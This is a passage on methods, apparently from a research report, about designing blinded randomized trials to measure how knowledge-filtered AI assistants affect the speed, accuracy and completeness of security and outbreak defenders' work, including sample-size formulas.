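Practitioners widely agree that it is hard to make a laboratory task realistic. One who was planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". Another pointed out that researchers have to restrict what participants can do to study anything, and that if they find no effect on one route, they learn nothing about the others. For example, a filtered assistant might slow defenders considerably when they write detection rules even if it doesn't slow them when they explain scripts.

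More realistic tasks usually give researchers less control. In a live security team, participants share information, interruptions affect how long their work takes, and nobody may know the right answer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes about 14 months of research inside a university's security team, where the researchers found controlled experiments infeasible because they wanted to disturb the analysts as little as possible. Bono's participants worked through a fixed queue of emails with known answers, which made their results easy to compare but left out most of the investigation.

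Giving participants evidence that has already been gathered can exaggerate how much filtering slows defenders. When handling an alert, the university team spent most of its time copying details between systems and waiting for results, and only a small part judging whether the intrusion was real. Suppose an alert takes 24 minutes of gathering evidence and 6 minutes of judgment, and filtering adds 3 minutes to the judgment. The real job then takes 10% longer. If the researchers supply the evidence, the task takes only 6 minutes without filtering, so the same delay makes it 50% longer. Researchers should either include evidence gathering in the task or report the delay in minutes and compare it with the length of the real job.

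GDPval has similar limits. Its tasks state the full context in advance and exclude work that depends on conversations with other people, specialist in-house software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Missing knowledge may harm defenders' work most when they are deciding what the problem is.

Most trial tasks are also much shorter than the projects they represent. Experts would need a median of 2.34 hours for the public GDPval tasks and 4 hours for the newer set in *Joules-to-GDP*, while an outbreak investigation can last for weeks. Small losses may build up over a long project. If each of five stages succeeds 95% of the time with full knowledge and 90% with filtering, and nobody corrects a mistake, the whole project succeeds 77% and 59% of the time respectively, which widens the gap from 5 percentage points to 18.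 The real gap could be smaller, because colleagues usually review important work and people learn where their assistant is weak.

Splitting a long project into parts gives some information about this. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend parts that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In an outbreak task, for example, everyone could receive the correct sequence analysis before looking for the source of infection. This shows which parts filtering makes harder, but it also stops early mistakes from affecting later parts. A few participants could therefore do the whole project without corrections, to test whether mistakes carry over as the calculation assumes.

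Short exchanges with a chatbot are even less representative of work that defenders delegate to AI agents. The agent in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* looked up addresses, searched logs and drafted a report, and analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, although the comparison relied on their own estimates of how long manual work took. A filtered agent that misses a lead early on may leave it out of the whole report, whereas a chatbot user chooses the next question herself.

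A trial meant to cover delegated work needs tasks that participants can hand over completely, including the search for evidence. It also has to account for what participants do while the assistant works. Some developers METR studied worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some took on different kinds of tasks because they had agents. Assigning fixed tasks keeps the arms comparable but misses changes in which tasks people take on. If defenders with the filtered assistant stopped attempting certain investigations, only a longer study of freely chosen work could detect it.

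### Handling sensitive material

The most useful tasks for studying filtering are also the riskiest to circulate. A full set of removed-knowledge tasks with model answers would be a compact guide to what the developer tried to remove, and conversations with the full-knowledge assistant could contain even more of that knowledge. Researchers need to protect both, even though they have vetted the participants.

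Misuse trials often reduce the danger by using harmless substitutes, such as the virus in Active Site's laboratory. In a defender trial, a substitute can hide the filter's effect. The filter may never have removed knowledge about the substitute, so both assistants could supply it and the trial would find no loss. A safer design uses real dual-use facts but asks only for the protective decision. For example, a reviewer might have to recognise that a DNA order is dangerous without explaining what someone could do with it. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that any practical procedure must remain harmless even if participants make likely mistakes.

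Trials can handle hostile computer files as Bono's did, by giving participants screenshots and cleaned attachments, disabling macros (small programs inside documents), and telling them not to open any links. Tasks that require running malware need isolated machines. Cleaning a file can remove the evidence that it is malicious, so an expert should confirm that each task is still solvable.

Real cases also contain personal and company information. The university security team ran its agent on its own hardware, which kept names and internal addresses inside the organization. A trial of frontier assistants may have to send material to the developer's servers. If so, researchers should replace each identifying detail with a consistent substitute before the trial, so that participants can still follow a suspicious computer from one log to the next.

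Keeping the tasks secret makes the results harder to check. Paskov and colleagues report suggestions to use advisory boards of subject experts and tiered access, in which the public sees enough to interpret a study and approved reviewers see the sensitive details. A defender trial could publish its sampling method, the number of tasks in each class and a few harmless examples, and let other vetted teams use the full set under the same controls. Secrecy would also keep the tasks out of future models' training data, so researchers could reuse them.

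## Measuring speed, accuracy and completeness

A participant in a defender trial might investigate a simulated break-in and write an incident report. Researchers then have to turn the report and the log of her work into scores that are comparable between both arms. Speed is how long she took. Accuracy is whether her conclusions are true and supported by evidence. Completeness is how much of the expected content the report includes.

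### Timing the work

The clock should start when the participant opens the case files and stop when she marks the report as ready. All the time in between counts, including time spent reading the assistant's replies. Some ChatGPT users in the laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues complained that its long answers slowed them down, and an assistant with more knowledge may give longer answers. Participants should do one task at a time. Active Site let people work on several tasks in parallel, so its completion times were only a rough guide to speed on any one task.

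Some participants will still be working when the session ends. Statisticians call their times censored, because researchers know only that these participants needed longer than the limit. This invented example has five people in each arm and a 90-minute limit.

| Arm | Minutes taken | Average of those who finished | Restricted mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-knowledge assistant | 50, 60, 70, 80, 85 | 69 | 69 |
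| Filtered assistant | 50, 60, 70, unfinished, unfinished | 60 | 72 |

If researchers leave out the unfinished tasks, the filtered assistant looks 9 minutes faster, even though two of its five users failed to finish. Restricted mean time corrects this by counting each unfinished task as the full 90 minutes. With T as the time a person needs and L as the limit,

restricted mean time = average of the smaller of T and L.

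If people who do not finish within 90 minutes are counted as taking 90, the filtered assistant is 3 minutes slower. This method treats someone who would have needed 91 minutes the same as someone who would have needed five hours, so researchers should also report how many people did not finish.

A participant who is called away after 30 minutes might have finished in 50, so she should not be counted as unfinished for the full 90. Researchers can use the participants who stayed to estimate the share who would still be working at each moment. Plotted over time, that share forms a curve, and the area under it up to the time limit is the restricted mean. This method works only if her reason for leaving had nothing to do with the task. Someone who gives up because the assistant is useless should be counted as unfinished for the full 90 minutes. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm's six-day lead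 in cell culture was a difference in restricted means.

### Wrong and unsupported conclusions

A conclusion is wrong if it contradicts the facts of the case. It is unsupported if the report gives no adequate evidence for it, even if it is true. If an intruder used a stolen password, a defender who names an infected attachment as the cause is wrong. A defender who names a stolen password because the assistant suggested it, without pointing to the sign-in records, has reached a correct but unsupported conclusion. Researchers should count wrong and unsupported conclusions separately, because a defender who guessed correctly may be wrong on the next case, and a manager can't check an unsupported conclusion before acting on it.

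Graders should open the cited log entry or paper to check that it supports the conclusion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, warn that a source can be about the right disease without containing the evidence that makes an answer correct.

A participant could keep her error rate low by writing almost nothing, so accuracy is only meaningful alongside completeness. The sentence "I could not determine what this script does" should lower the completeness score, but it isn't an error. An analyst who admits not knowing can pass the script to a specialist, while a wrong explanation may end the investigation.

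### Scoring what a report leaves out

Researchers can measure completeness with a checklist of required findings, weighted by how much harm each omission would cause. *First, do NOHARM* offers a model from medicine. Its researchers had eight language models propose suitable and unsuitable actions for 100 consultations between general doctors and specialists, then merged the proposals into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option on a nine-point scale, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 8 and 24, and partly addressed options earned half credit. Omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors, so a trial that checked only for false statements could miss most of the severe errors.

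In a defender trial, experts should write the checklist from the known facts of the case before they read any reports. They should not ask either trial assistant for suggestions, because a list based on one assistant's knowledge would favour its users. Let w be the weight of a finding, and let c be 1 if the report states it correctly and with evidence, 0.5 if it does so in part and 0 otherwise. Then

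completeness = (sum of w × c) / (sum of w).

Suppose two reports on the same break-in are scored on a checklist of ten findings. The one critical finding is that the intruder left a second, hidden way into the network. Three findings are moderate, such as which accounts the intruder used, and six are minor, such as the exact time of the first sign-in. Report A took 40 minutes and omits only the hidden way in, while Report B took 80 minutes and includes all ten findings. Suppose also that the researchers combine completeness with speed by deducting half a point for every minute.

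| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, all findings weighted equally | 9/10 = 90% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Score after deducting for time | 90 − 20 = 70 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Completeness, findings weighted 1, 8 and 24 | 30/54 = 56% | 54/54 = 100% |
| Score after deducting for time | 56 − 20 = 36 | 100 − 40 = 60 |

Report A scores higher than Report B with equal weights but much lower with harm weights. Most employers would surely prefer Report B, because the intruder can regain access after Report A.

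The order of the two reports also depends on how many points are deducted per minute. They would tie at a quarter of a point per minute with equal weights, and at about 1.1 points with harm weights. Nobody knows the right deduction for defensive work in general, so it is better to report completeness and time separately. The harm weights are partly arbitrary too. *First, do NOHARM* uses 1, 8 and 24 because its ranking of AI systems was stable around those values, without a measurement showing that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one. A defender trial should fix its weights in advance and also publish the results with equal weights.

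### Trading speed for quality

People can usually finish sooner by checking less. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Bono and Xu consider comparisons of two groups' speeds uninformative when one group is systematically more accurate.

One remedy is to give all participants the same time limit and compare the quality of their work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians with and without a language model and gave them 60 minutes for up to six cases, according to ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. In a defender trial, participants could mark their report as ready before the limit, then use the remaining time to check it, so that researchers would have both a completion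 time and a final report.

The other remedy is to hold quality constant by having everyone continue until their work meets a standard, and then compare times. This suits a task like writing a detection rule, which participants can test against a sample attack. It doesn't work well for incident reports, because someone would have to tell participants when their reports were not good enough, and that would alert them to the confident errors that are most important to observe in the trial.

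Researchers can also try to adjust statistically for differences in quality. Bono and Xu estimated how long the group without Copilot would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. Suppose users of the filtered assistant average 60 points in 70 minutes, and users of the full-knowledge assistant average 75 points in 72 minutes. If each additional point goes with 0.8 additional minutes among the filtered assistant's users, they would need 70 + 0.8 × 15 = 82 minutes to reach 75 points. They would then be 10 minutes slower than the other group, although their unadjusted average is 2 minutes faster.

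The 0.8 is the weak part of this calculation because it comes from comparing different people. In Bono and Xu's trial, people without Copilot who spent longer on the multiple-choice questions tended to be less accurate, probably because those who knew the answer gave it right away. We can't use such a comparison to estimate how much an extra minute would improve someone's accuracy. For incident reports, it is safer to give everyone the same amount of time.

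Payment also influences how participants trade speed for quality. Bono rewarded both speed and quality, and gave analysts four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, because misses harm a company more than false alarms do. For the same reason, a trial could base defenders' bonuses on the harm-weighted checklist.

### Errors that nobody notices

A filtered assistant may do the most damage when an expert accepts a confident wrong answer from it, because she may then base her whole report on that answer.

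Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

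Whether an assistant misses a threat or raises a false alarm can matter as much as the user's experience. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts were much more likely to miss a malicious email when the agent wrongly called it harmless. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict flagged it too, compared with 48% of the control arm, but chance could easily explain that difference. If the same holds for filtering, an assistant that overlooks threats will do more harm than one that raises false alarms.

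People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it seems to have evidence behind it. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI assistant's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize the quality of the sources. Still, a filtered assistant with web search could plausibly attach a relevant-looking paper to a false claim.

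Asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice reveals exactly who changed their mind, but it also makes people commit to a view, which analysts at work may not do before they consult an assistant. It is better to let participants in the main trial work normally and then go through the logs. For every false statement that the assistant makes about a checklist item, researchers can record whether the participant:

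- noticed it, by disputing it in the chat or naming it in a questionnaire afterwards
- checked it, by searching, opening a source or testing the claim
- repeated it in the final report

One person may do all three, for example by doubting a claim, finding a misleading source and then accepting the claim. Participants have to answer the questionnaire after they submit the report, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for mistakes.

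Participants in the two arms will see different errors, so comparing the share they catch can mislead. Suppose the filtered assistant makes 2 false statements per task and its users repeat 40% of them, while the full-knowledge assistant makes 0.5 and its users repeat 50%. Users of the filtered assistant catch a larger share (60% against 50%), but 0.8 errors per task reach their reports, against 0.25 in the other arm. Random assignment makes it fair to compare errors in final reports, but not the share of errors that people caught.

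Errors may also be too rare to study well. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial with pathologists, the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Researchers can plant errors to get more cases, as Bono did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also does this, comparing physicians who receive erroneous advice with those who receive error-free advice. Planted errors help measure how often defenders catch a mistake, but researchers need the assistants' own mistakes to measure how many more mistakes filtering causes.

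### Searching for what the assistant lacks

An expert who realises that the assistant lacks some information can search for it herself. Her report may then be just as accurate but take longer to finish. People seem to use AI and search engines as substitutes. In Active Site's trial, participants in the AI arm made fewer internet searches than those who had only the internet.

The time limit determines which outcome shows the harm. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes with the full-knowledge assistant and 75 with the filtered one, because of the extra searching. Without a time limit, the reports are equally good, and the harm appears only as the extra 15 minutes. With a 60-minute limit, users of the filtered assistant hand in unfinished reports, and the harm appears as omissions. Researchers who set a generous limit and measured only accuracy would find no harm. They should therefore base the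 limit on the deadlines that defenders face at work.

Researchers should also log each search, how long it took and whether it turned up the missing fact. Participants may search because the assistant had no answer or because they want to verify the one it gave, and researchers can usually tell which from the chat just before the search. Users of the full-knowledge assistant will verify answers too, so the search time that filtering adds is the difference in total search time between the arms. Researchers should include search time in completion time, since it is part of the time defenders lose.

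### Grading the reports

Two experts should grade each report independently, without knowing which assistant the participant used. Grading is easier if the checklist items are factual. For example, "identifies the second way into the network" is a better item than "analyzes the intrusion thoroughly", for the same reason that Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer a measured quantity to an observer's note of "a high yield".

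The percentage of items on which graders agree can be flattering. If each of them marks a finding as present in 90% of reports, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these graders agree on 90% of reports, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.44. For total scores, researchers can use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum of about 0.70, along with practice sessions and checks that graders don't become stricter or more lenient over time.

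A third expert can settle disagreements between two graders, but researchers should publish how closely the two agreed beforehand. Even perfect agreement does not prove that the graders are right, because two experts with similar training can make the same mistake.

Language models could do some of this work cheaply. On 1,410 judgments in *First, do NOHARM*, a machine grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). But the grader often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. Models may also give higher ratings to writing that resembles their own. The researchers tested for this with graders from other companies, which still gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings.

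Hazardous subjects add problems that a medical test would not reveal. A grading model may refuse to read the material or lack the knowledge to judge a claim. It can also agree with experts on average but fail on the few critical findings. The most serious problem would be a grader that makes different mistakes in the two arms, for instance by marking down vague wording that is more common among users of the filtered assistant. Experts should therefore grade all critical findings and look for wrong conclusions themselves. A model could grade the minor findings once researchers have compared its grades with the experts' on reports from both arms.

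### What participants can and cannot report

Questionnaires can measure effort that doesn't show in the finished report. An expert with a poor assistant may keep up her standard by working harder, but she might not manage that through a long shift. On NASA-TLX, a widely used workload questionnaire, people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. Bono and Xu used their own questions in their trial. Administrators with Copilot rated how draining the work was at 21 out of 100, compared with 37 for those without it.

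These ratings cannot replace measured outcomes. METR's developers felt faster with AI when they were slower. Copilot saved Bono and Xu's participants about 18 minutes on average, but 42% of its users thought it had saved them more than 30. Opinions can also change during a study. In Active Site's trial, people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. Participants also cannot report errors they never noticed.

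### Choosing one primary outcome

The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will show an effect by chance. If filtering had no effect and researchers tested three independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one apparent effect would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Researchers might also be tempted to emphasize whichever outcome looked most striking. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends choosing either a single primary outcome or a combined score, and fixing the score's weights, before the trial begins.

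The best measure for a defender trial is probably the harm-weighted completeness of the report after a fixed time, with credit only for findings that are correct and supported. Each of the main ways that filtering could harm the work would lower this score. An expert who accepts a false explanation loses credit for that finding, one who searches for the right explanation has less time for other findings, and one who never thinks of it leaves the finding out. Because the time is fixed, researchers also don't have to decide how to weigh speed against completeness.

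A graded score also measures partial success, unlike Active Site's pass-or-fail primary outcome. Wrong conclusions per report and restricted mean time should be secondary outcomes, because the checklist score doesn't reflect false claims about unlisted items or how early people finish.

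## Blinding participants, graders and analysts

Blinding means keeping people unaware of which arm a participant is in, so that knowing cannot affect the results. A defender who knows her assistant is filtered may check everything twice or give up early. A grader who expects filtering to make the work worse may read an ambiguous sentence as an omission. Researchers can blind graders and analysts almost completely, but participants are harder to blind because they spend hours questioning the assistant.

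### How Active Site hid the arms

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that Active Site blinded nearly everyone except the participants. An independent statistician assigned the participants using a public source of random numbers, and registered in advance which numbers to use so that others could audit the draw. The statistician loaded the list of assignments directly into the trial's database, which hid it from the staff. Without this step, called allocation concealment, staff in a trial that enrols people one at a time might hold back a promising recruit until their preferred arm came up.

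The two arms worked in separate rooms, so anyone who collected a sample there would know its arm. Active Site therefore gave each participant a secret code, such as WZQZ, to put on samples, and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everything else. Two coordinators with no part in the design, grading or analysis acted as couriers. The laboratory tested samples from both arms in mixed batches so that staff could not infer a sample's arm from its arrival time.

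The analysts wrote their plan and code before they learned which participants were in which arm. This protected the result when, after the study had ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of the original. If they had known the arms, readers could reasonably have suspected them of choosing a threshold that favoured one side.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying data from the files, shuffling their order and using graders who have no other role in the study. Most of this procedure would work for written reports. Graders in a defender trial should also never see the chat logs, which would often reveal the participant's arm. Someone has to read those logs to trace the assistant's false statements, so a separate team should do it.

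Researchers can test graders' blinding by asking them to guess which arm each participant was in, and should analyze each grader's guesses separately. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, a trial of massage-like treatment, the assessors seemed well blinded as a group, but one had answered "I do not know" every time and another leaned towards guessing that people had received the real treatment.

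### What participants' beliefs can change

An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by what participants believe about their tool. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles, and some falsely believed that an AI was supporting them. That belief raised their expectations, and people with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles. Warnings may not remove such optimism. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) found that people expected a sham AI to help them even when they were told it would make them perform worse.

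Newer experiments suggest that participants' beliefs about a tool change their opinions more than their results. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse that the researchers sometimes presented as AI-assisted. The AI label raised the students' expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but they were no faster or more accurate.

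In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants read an accurate, overly flattering or overly modest description of an AI model, then used one of six models to make images, write a message and invent acronyms. Better models led to better work, but the description had no significant effect on quality. It did affect how participants rated the model and, on the acronym task, how they used it. Participants who overestimated the model submitted acronyms about twice as close to its wording as those who underestimated it.

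This is mildly reassuring for a trial that grades finished reports. But Morabito and colleagues point out that trust matters more when people have to decide whether to accept advice, because that decision determines whether the answer is right. Defenders make such decisions constantly. A defender who suspects that her assistant is filtered may catch a false claim she would otherwise have repeated, or may waste time checking a true one. A failure of blinding could therefore make the loss from filtering look smaller or larger than it is.

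### Blinding participants when both arms have AI

Zhang and colleagues did not blind their participants because, they write, "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". People with only the internet can see that they have no assistant. In a defender trial, every participant has an assistant, and the filtered version is much like a placebo because it lacks the removed knowledge but looks the same and should handle most ordinary work equally well. Researchers can therefore blind participants, at least in principle.

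Two medical trials show that experts can fail to tell an AI's work from a person's. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans that either an AI or a technician had already measured. They guessed the source correctly for 32% of the scans and incorrectly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists did no better at telling an AI's work from a junior doctor's, guessing correctly 27% of the time and incorrectly 25% of the time.

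Blinded professionals may still notice differences in quality. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 56 professionals judged software repairs without knowing which of two models had written them, and one model's repairs scored higher on all six criteria. But these professionals judged finished work and couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions, whereas a defender can.

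### How the filtered assistant could give itself away

Participants may realise that they have the filtered assistant if it hedges often, says it does not recognise a mutation or makes a mistake they notice. It may also refuse more often than the unfiltered assistant, even if both had the same refusal training. Experts are the most likely to notice, since a virologist can test the assistant on a finding from her own paper. Participants who believe a confident wrong answer will remain blinded, so blinding will fail unevenly.

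Crossover designs make it harder to blind participants. A participant who used one assistant in the morning can ask the other the same question in the afternoon and easily notice small differences in style. In a parallel design, she can compare her assistant only with the commercial ones she knows from work.

If the invitation mentions hazard filtering, many defenders will probably start by asking the assistant about dangerous pathogens. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* suggests that hiding a study's purpose can reduce expectancy effects even when participants correctly guess their diet. Researchers could truthfully describe the trial to defenders as a comparison of two versions of an assistant trained on different data.

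### Remedies and their side effects

Researchers can make the assistants harder to tell apart, but each remedy may distort what they measure.

| Remedy | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| One website for both assistants | Defenders may lose features and connections to other tools that they use at work |
| The same tone, length and speed | Delaying the faster assistant wastes its users' time; a fixed length forces padding or cuts |
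| The same rule for admitting uncertainty | Discouraging "I don't know" makes the filtered assistant guess more; too much caution makes the full-knowledge assistant withhold what it knows |
| One neutral name for both assistants | Users lack the brand reputation that normally affects their trust |
| Crossover sessions several weeks apart | More people drop out, and their skills may change in between |

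Providing every model through a single website is practical even in a large trial. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave over 500 professionals one of 13 models or no AI, and provided all the models through one custom-built site. Merali cautions that the site's plain chat format, with few tools, may have understated what the models could do. The cardiology study by He and colleagues also limited its AI. The AI could measure every heartbeat in a scan, but the researchers showed cardiologists only one so that its work would look like a technician's.

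Researchers should hide differences between the assistants that have nothing to do with the missing knowledge, such as server speed, but leave the effects of filtering in place even if participants notice them. Instructions about expressing uncertainty need the most care. For example, if both assistants are instructed to tell users whenever they are less than 60% confident, the filtered one might do this in 20% of its answers and the other in 5%. Making the two percentages match would improve the blinding, but it would also change how filtering affects users.

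### Checking whether blinding worked

To check the blinding, researchers can ask participants which assistant they think they had. Bang's index summarizes the answers for one arm:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all participants in the arm.

If 18 of 30 people with the filtered assistant guess right, 6 guess wrong and 6 do not know, the index is (18 − 6) / 30 = 0.4. Random guessing gives about 0. The index is 1 if everyone guesses right and −1 if everyone guesses wrong.

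Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call the usual limits for good blinding (0.2, or a more lenient 0.3) ad hoc. An index of 0.4 exceeds both, but with 30 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.69, so blinding may have failed slightly or badly.

One arm's index alone can also mislead, because people in both arms may lean towards the same guess. The filtered arm scores 0.4 in both of these invented cases.

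| Case and arm | Guess full-knowledge | Guess filtered | Do not know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants can tell: full-knowledge arm | 18 | 6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Participants can tell: filtered arm | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Everyone is suspicious: full-knowledge arm | 6 | 18 | 6 | −0.4 |
| Everyone is suspicious: filtered arm | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0.4 |

When everyone is suspicious, people's guesses don't depend on which arm they are in. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* makes this objection using an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 people in the real arm and 36 of 45 in the sham arm thought they had received real acupuncture. Adding the two arms' indices helps tell the two cases above apart, since the sum is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second.

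People who answer "do not know" can also have a suspicion about their assignment. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports a surgical trial with 26 participants in which researchers pressed those who were undecided to guess. The blinding index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one arm and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With so few people, a handful of answers can change the conclusion, so researchers should report the results with and without the forced guesses.

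Even a high index in both arms does not prove that information leaked. Suppose a defender misses a mutation because her assistant lacks information about it, later realises why, and correctly guesses that she had the filtered assistant. Both the omission and the guess result from a real weakness in the assistant, which the trial is meant to measure. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* similarly warns that a correct guess made during or after a trial may result from a true effect of the treatment.

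Participants' outcomes can influence their guesses about which treatment they received, even when the treatment has no effect. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, surveyed women in two trials of a procedure meant to help them conceive. The procedure had no apparent effect on pregnancy. But among women who first guessed their treatment at the end, all nine who had conceived after the real procedure and five of the eight who had conceived after the sham thought they had received the real one. A defender whose report went well may likewise guess that they had the full-knowledge assistant.

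A defender trial could use its control tasks, which are unrelated to the filtered subject, to separate leaks from real weaknesses. If participants who have done only these tasks can already tell which assistant they have, something other than poor help with the filtered subject has probably given it away. Only a randomly chosen half should be asked to guess at this point, because the question may prompt people to look for clues. Lensen and colleagues also randomized when participants guessed, and asked for their reasons. In a defender trial, "it was slow" would suggest a leak, while "it didn't know the mutation" would suggest a real weakness.

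### The case for telling participants

The main argument for an open trial, in which participants know their arm, is that people learn the limits of their tools and work around them. An analyst who knows that her assistant lacks virology knowledge will go straight to the journals. She can't do this in a blinded trial, which may therefore overstate the harm to experienced users. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a choice between treating expectations as a bias to remove and as part of how people really use AI. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that blinding takes effort and money, makes recruitment harder and makes a trial less like routine practice.

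But developers disclose so little about filtering that many users of commercial assistants do not know what their assistant lacks, so the blinded trial is more realistic for them. In an open trial, knowing their assignment can also affect whether participants stay and follow the rules. Lensen and colleagues report that in earlier open trials of the same fertility procedure, more people in the control arms broke the protocol. Some withdrew because they were unhappy with their assignment, and 8 of 674 had the procedure done privately. Defenders who know they have the worse assistant could likewise open a commercial chatbot in seconds.

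The best compromise is probably a blinded main comparison with a small open arm, whose members use the filtered assistant after reading a plain list of the subjects it lacks. Suppose the average completeness scores are 80 with the full-knowledge assistant, 70 with the filtered one and 76 in the open arm. Filtering then lowers uninformed users' scores by 10 points, and a warning recovers 6 of them. A developer could provide such a warning at almost no cost. But if the open arm scored 65, the warning would have lowered scores further, perhaps by making people distrust correct answers. A small arm can give only a rough estimate of the warning's effect. Researchers could use the search logs to help determine whether people had worked around the gap or given up.

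### Consent and debriefing

People can consent to not knowing which arm they are in, so researchers don't need to lie about it. In a defender trial, the consent form can state that each participant will receive one of two versions of the assistant, that either may lack knowledge or give wrong answers, that researchers will record the conversations and that everyone will learn their arm at the end. von Felten and colleagues had to do more to make their story believable, including staging a setup error and having students rest a hand on a sensor that measured nothing. Planting errors in the assistant's answers would be deception, which according to *Principles and Guidelines* requires an ethics board's approval and a debriefing.

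Debriefing is especially important in these trials because a defender could take a false belief about a real pathogen or security hole back to work. Researchers should correct the assistant's important mistakes soon after each session, in both arms. They should wait until the last participant has finished to reveal who was in which arm, because early participants could tell colleagues what to look for.

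*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read a full explanation before receiving their completion code, and could then withdraw their data. A defender trial could offer the same choice, but should report how many people in each arm withdraw. If people embarrassed by the filtered assistant withdrew most often, the trial would underestimate how much filtering hurts defenders' work.

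## Sample size and statistical analysis

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to decide how many defenders the trial needs. A trial with too few can easily miss a real loss from filtering, while one with too many takes outbreak analysts and security engineers away from their work unnecessarily. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when none exists (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power).

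### The formula for two separate groups

A trial might be designed to detect whether filtering makes work take 20% longer. That delay would add 12 minutes to a one-hour task and 24 minutes to a two-hour task, but it would add the same amount, ln(1.2) or about 0.182, to the natural logarithm of either time. Researchers can therefore analyze the logarithm of time when tasks differ in length. This also reduces the influence of a few very slow participants on the average.

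In a parallel design, each person uses one assistant. If results have variance σ² and each arm has n people, the average of one arm has variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n, and the square root of that is its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the result. A difference counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. To pass that limit in 80% of trials, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. With Δ for the true effect, this means

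Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/n).

Solving for n gives the standard formula, which *Statistical primer* sets out for comparing any two averages:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ².

The number of people needed per arm is twice the variance, times the square of the sum of the z-values for significance and power, divided by the square of the effect. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed.

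Nobody has measured how much task times vary for defenders using these assistants. For illustration, suppose that log task times have a variance of 0.18 between people and another 0.18 within each person from task to task. Someone one standard deviation slower than the average person would then take about 53% longer.

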